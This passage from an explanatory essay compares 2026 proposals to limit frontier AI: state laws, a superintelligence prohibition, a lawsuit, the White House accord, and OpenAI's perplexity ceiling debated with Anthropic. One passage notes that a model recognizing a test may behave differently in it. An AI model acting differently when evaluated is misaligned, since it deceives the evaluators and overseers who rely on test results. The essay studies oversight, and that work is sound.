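| SB 53 | Its framework, new frontier models and serious incidents | California's attorney general, and a court | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
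| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | New York's attorney general and a new state office | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Embedded assessors | What its agreement with them covers | The assessors | Public criticism |

The people with the best information have the least power to impose consequences. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict what a bank does, but METR can only publish its opinion. Under the attorneys general's conditions, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the outside assessors cannot. Anthropic's trust may be an exception, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the stock filing that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

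State officials have more power but less information, because SB 53 does not require a lab to send them the evidence that METR saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. That would let lawmakers see the evidence while keeping it from other labs.

Anthropic accepts that its own policy is not the best arrangement. It writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case was good enough. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets anyone keep a model off the market because its developer's case is too weak.

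## The 2026 proposals to limit superintelligence

The laws in California and New York don't limit how capable a model labs may build. Since October 2025, campaigners, scientists and some of the labs have asked for such a limit. A limit needs a definition as much as a goal does, and needs it earlier. Observers could wait until the Apollo astronauts were home to decide whether NASA had succeeded, but a company has to know whether a model would exceed the limit before it finishes building it.

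### A prohibition and a lawsuit

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably.

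That definition clearly excludes a chess program and clearly includes a machine that does all mental work far better than anyone. The models that labs are likely to build next fall in between, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether beating everyone at 90 percent of mental tasks is enough for "essentially all".

Labs also improve their models in steps, and no single step has to be obviously prohibited. A lab could believe that every model it trained complied with the prohibition, and discover that it had built a prohibited system only after testing the finished model.

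The conditions for lifting the prohibition are partly testable. A government could measure public support with polls or a referendum. Scientific consensus would be harder to establish, because someone would have to decide which scientists to ask and how many of them could disagree.

A supporter could fairly reply that one sentence is not a draft law. Lawmakers who accepted the idea could set a limit well short of superintelligence, just as a speed limit makes driving safer without defining dangerous driving. That would work if they could find a measure that rises with the danger and that an inspector can read.

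The next attempt was a lawsuit that the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. It seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

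A judge could find a business practice unfair without knowing what superintelligence is, as in California's own suit against OpenAI, but writing a remedy would be harder. A court order has to state what is banned clearly enough for the court to tell whether the companies have obeyed, and "most advanced" describes a different model every few months. If the judge banned work on whichever model was best, a company could improve its second-best model until it became the best. The order would need a fixed limit, such as the tested abilities of the models on sale on a certain date, and experts for both sides would then argue about the tests.

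### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord does not limit how capable a model may be. It asks companies for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

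- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord apparently does not define superintelligence, and its duties apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. An executive order issued the same day does define it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's wording, under which "Super Intelligence" now means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based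 system, including a spam filter, that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

Under this definition, the labs reached superintelligence years ago, so the word cannot mark a limit. Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If Congress followed both requests literally, the ban would cover spam filters.

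Congress is unlikely to use the new term carelessly. Representative Ted Lieu has promised that Congress will apply it only to a large language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or is close to it, though someone would still have to define that bar. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the old term.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The outside auditor would improve on self-assessment if the companies follow through. But the auditor would judge whether the controls work, and a company with excellent controls could build a model of any capability. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions a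 planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could consider how capable models should be allowed to become if it had the power.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Less than two months later OpenAI suggested a number they might use.

### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) that labs should use a quantity called perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

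A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss measures how little probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then:

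loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, the loss, is about 0.92, which gives a perplexity of about 2.5. This is equivalent to choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens on average. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

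OpenAI published the loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It tested every model on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. The table converts the losses to perplexity, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual. The probability column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the correct tokens.

| Loss | Perplexity | Probability of correct token | Abilities that came with it |
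|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to mathematical problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

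The loss figures also appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The fuller list of abilities comes from *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese article on the technology site DoNews about Pachocki's post.

The fall from 2.69 to 2.14 looks small for the difference between a chatbot and a system that solves famous open problems. One reason is that no model can predict text perfectly. A programmer may give a variable any of several sensible names, and even the most intelligent model could not know which. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable. If the unavoidable part is 0.3, the corresponding fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same fall removed nearly 60 percent. When loss is already close to the unavoidable part, a tiny improvement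 could bring a very large gain in ability.

### Why OpenAI wants a limit on loss

Pachocki's argument starts from the view that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, and that prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly draw it out. On this view, progress in pretraining is an early sign of abilities that may appear later, perhaps without anyone having aimed for them.

That progress has recently become much faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the expected window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

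Pachocki thinks AI could start contributing ideas for better algorithms and bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as early as 2027. He expects methods for aligning and monitoring models to improve more slowly. So he wants the labs to agree on a ceiling, based on perplexity and other measures, and to exceed it only after reaching specific safety milestones. One such milestone might be a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The labs would then set a new ceiling and new milestones.

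This proposal is much better specified than a prohibition on superintelligence. It would have a test, which is whether the loss is below the agreed figure, and a stopping rule, since a lab that reached the limit would have to wait for the milestone. It also improves on the computing thresholds in state law because it would cover gains from more efficient algorithms, which can lower the loss without more computing power.

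Labs can also forecast loss, which is an important advantage for a limit. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. A lab could therefore learn from small experiments that a planned model would probably exceed the limit, and an inspector could ask to see the forecast.

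The table was easy to fill in for past models because people had already used them, but forecasting the abilities of future models is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's graph by observing that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki's entry for 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess, so labs that set a ceiling at, say, 0.72 would not know which abilities it protected them from.

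OpenAI's figures are also limited because they measure prediction only on held-out code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes them as rare transparency and evidence that pretraining is still improving. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the graph is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts that it is possible, noting that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

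### A limit relative to people

OpenAI returned to the subject on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. The paper gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The first of its two principles is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

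Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on these limits. Their post leaves out where the first limit would be set, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary named after the post, Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

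That criticism is a little harsh, because the second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer, which neither California's law nor New York's does. If OpenAI had named a first threshold and someone to judge its safeguards, the principle would have been a stronger rule than any in force.

The first principle is harder to fix, because "relative to people" requires a way to measure people. Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI had put forward eight days earlier, can't provide one. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that even small language models predicted the next token of web text better than humans did. By that measure, every chatbot since 2022 has been superhuman, including those that could not reliably count the letters in a word.

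The limits also depend on whether human capabilities include what people can do with AI. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows "and as human capabilities grow". If human capabilities means what a person can do unaided, they will hardly change in a decade, and the limit would stay where it was unless safety improved. If it means what a person can do with the help of AI, each new model would make people more capable and justify a higher limit for the next one, so the limit would only reflect what the labs had already released.

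On the same day, Amodei, who was worried about recursive self-improvement, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He announced the delay to Anthropic's next model and said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

A waiting period doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, only a rule for what counts as a new frontier model, which is much easier to define. Without that rule, a company might treat a small update as the old model and skip the wait. But a waiting period doesn't limit how capable models can become. A lab that waited two weeks each time would be somewhat delayed but could still build something it could not control.

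### Anthropic's objections to a cap on loss

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded to OpenAI's proposal with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns in later training, that labs could game it, and that nobody can properly compare it between labs.

His figures for two OpenAI models clearly illustrate the first objection. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. o3 was a reasoning model, meaning OpenAI had trained it further to work through a problem in writing before answering. The capability index combines scores from many benchmarks.

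| Model | Loss | Capability index | Under a cap at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |

A cap at 0.89 forbids any model with a loss below that. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. No limit on loss alone could have stopped only o3, because any cap high enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5.

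These two models were not an isolated case. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress came from training done after pretraining. A cap set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed most of the improvement that users noticed before 2026. Like such a cap, Japan's target for inferences per second measured only part of what makes a system capable.

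A lab could also game the cap without much difficulty. OpenAI's test set consists of code, so a lab that wanted to keep its loss above the cap could, for example, leave much of the code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterward. Its loss on the test would be higher, but the finished model might be just as good at programming. Loss has been a fairly reliable measure because labs have normally wanted it to be as low as possible, but a cap would give them a reason to make it look high.

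Losses are hard to compare across labs partly because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one company divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their models' average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. A rule banning models with an average loss below 0.80 would make only the second model illegal. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but the labs would still have to agree on the text. A model trained on similar code would have an advantage on OpenAI's codebase, and a shared test set could end up in somebody's training data once everyone had a copy.

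Pachocki had already conceded much of this. He wrote that step-by-step reasoning improves a model's performance without lowering its perplexity, and that different companies' data are hard to compare. He also proposed using other measures alongside perplexity. Kaplan's example is therefore a decisive objection to a cap on loss alone, but it does not show that loss is useless as one of several warnings.

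Kaplan would rather base limits on what models can do once all their training is finished. These capabilities are closer to what people worry about, and measuring them would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But someone has to choose the tests, and models can become too good for them, as they did for Anthropic's best research tests by August. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it. And although a lab can forecast loss from small experiments, it can't test a finished model until it has built one.

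Each measure could catch models that the other misses. Suppose the labs agreed to stop and show their safeguards whenever a planned model's forecast loss fell below 0.89 or a finished model's index rose above 145. GPT-4.5 would have triggered the first condition and o3 the second. GPT-4.5 would have been a false alarm, but a company can recover more easily from an unnecessary review than from a dangerous model that nobody reviewed. However, labs would have to justify two thresholds instead of one, and nobody has agreed what level of either measure indicates danger.

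### Who would enforce a limit

A limit's end test is whatever would show an outsider that a company had reached the limit, and its stopping rule is what the company would then have to do.

| Proposal | End test | Stopping rule | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prohibition | A definition in words, without a measure | No development until there is scientific consensus and public support | None named |
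| Public Citizen suit | "Most advanced", which a judge would have to define | Development halts | A court |
| White House accord | None | None based on capability | An auditor, for the controls only |
| Pachocki's ceiling | Loss and other measures, at levels not yet agreed | Wait for specific safety milestones | None agreed |
| Altman and Brockman's principles | None yet | Show sufficient safeguards before each threshold | None named |
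| Amodei's waiting period | The arrival of a new frontier model | Wait 14 days before using it to improve others | None, since Anthropic applies it to itself |
| Kaplan's capability measures | Test results for finished models, at levels not yet agreed | Depends on the limit that labs or lawmakers adopt | Evaluators could check the scores |

Only the court could stop an unwilling company, and it would have to devise its own test. The labs have done more work on tests, but have not offered anyone else the power to act on the results.

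Evaluators could soon supply part of what is missing. METR already has staff or agreements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It could keep a secret set of text, run each company's models on it before and after further training, and publish the results on a common scale, though it could not stop a model that exceeded the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR has called perplexity a natural metric for such limits and hopes other companies will publish their models' perplexity.

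Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House accord, since its signatories promised to develop safety standards together. The six companies could agree on a numerical limit there, but they would be setting it for themselves, under an accord with no penalties.
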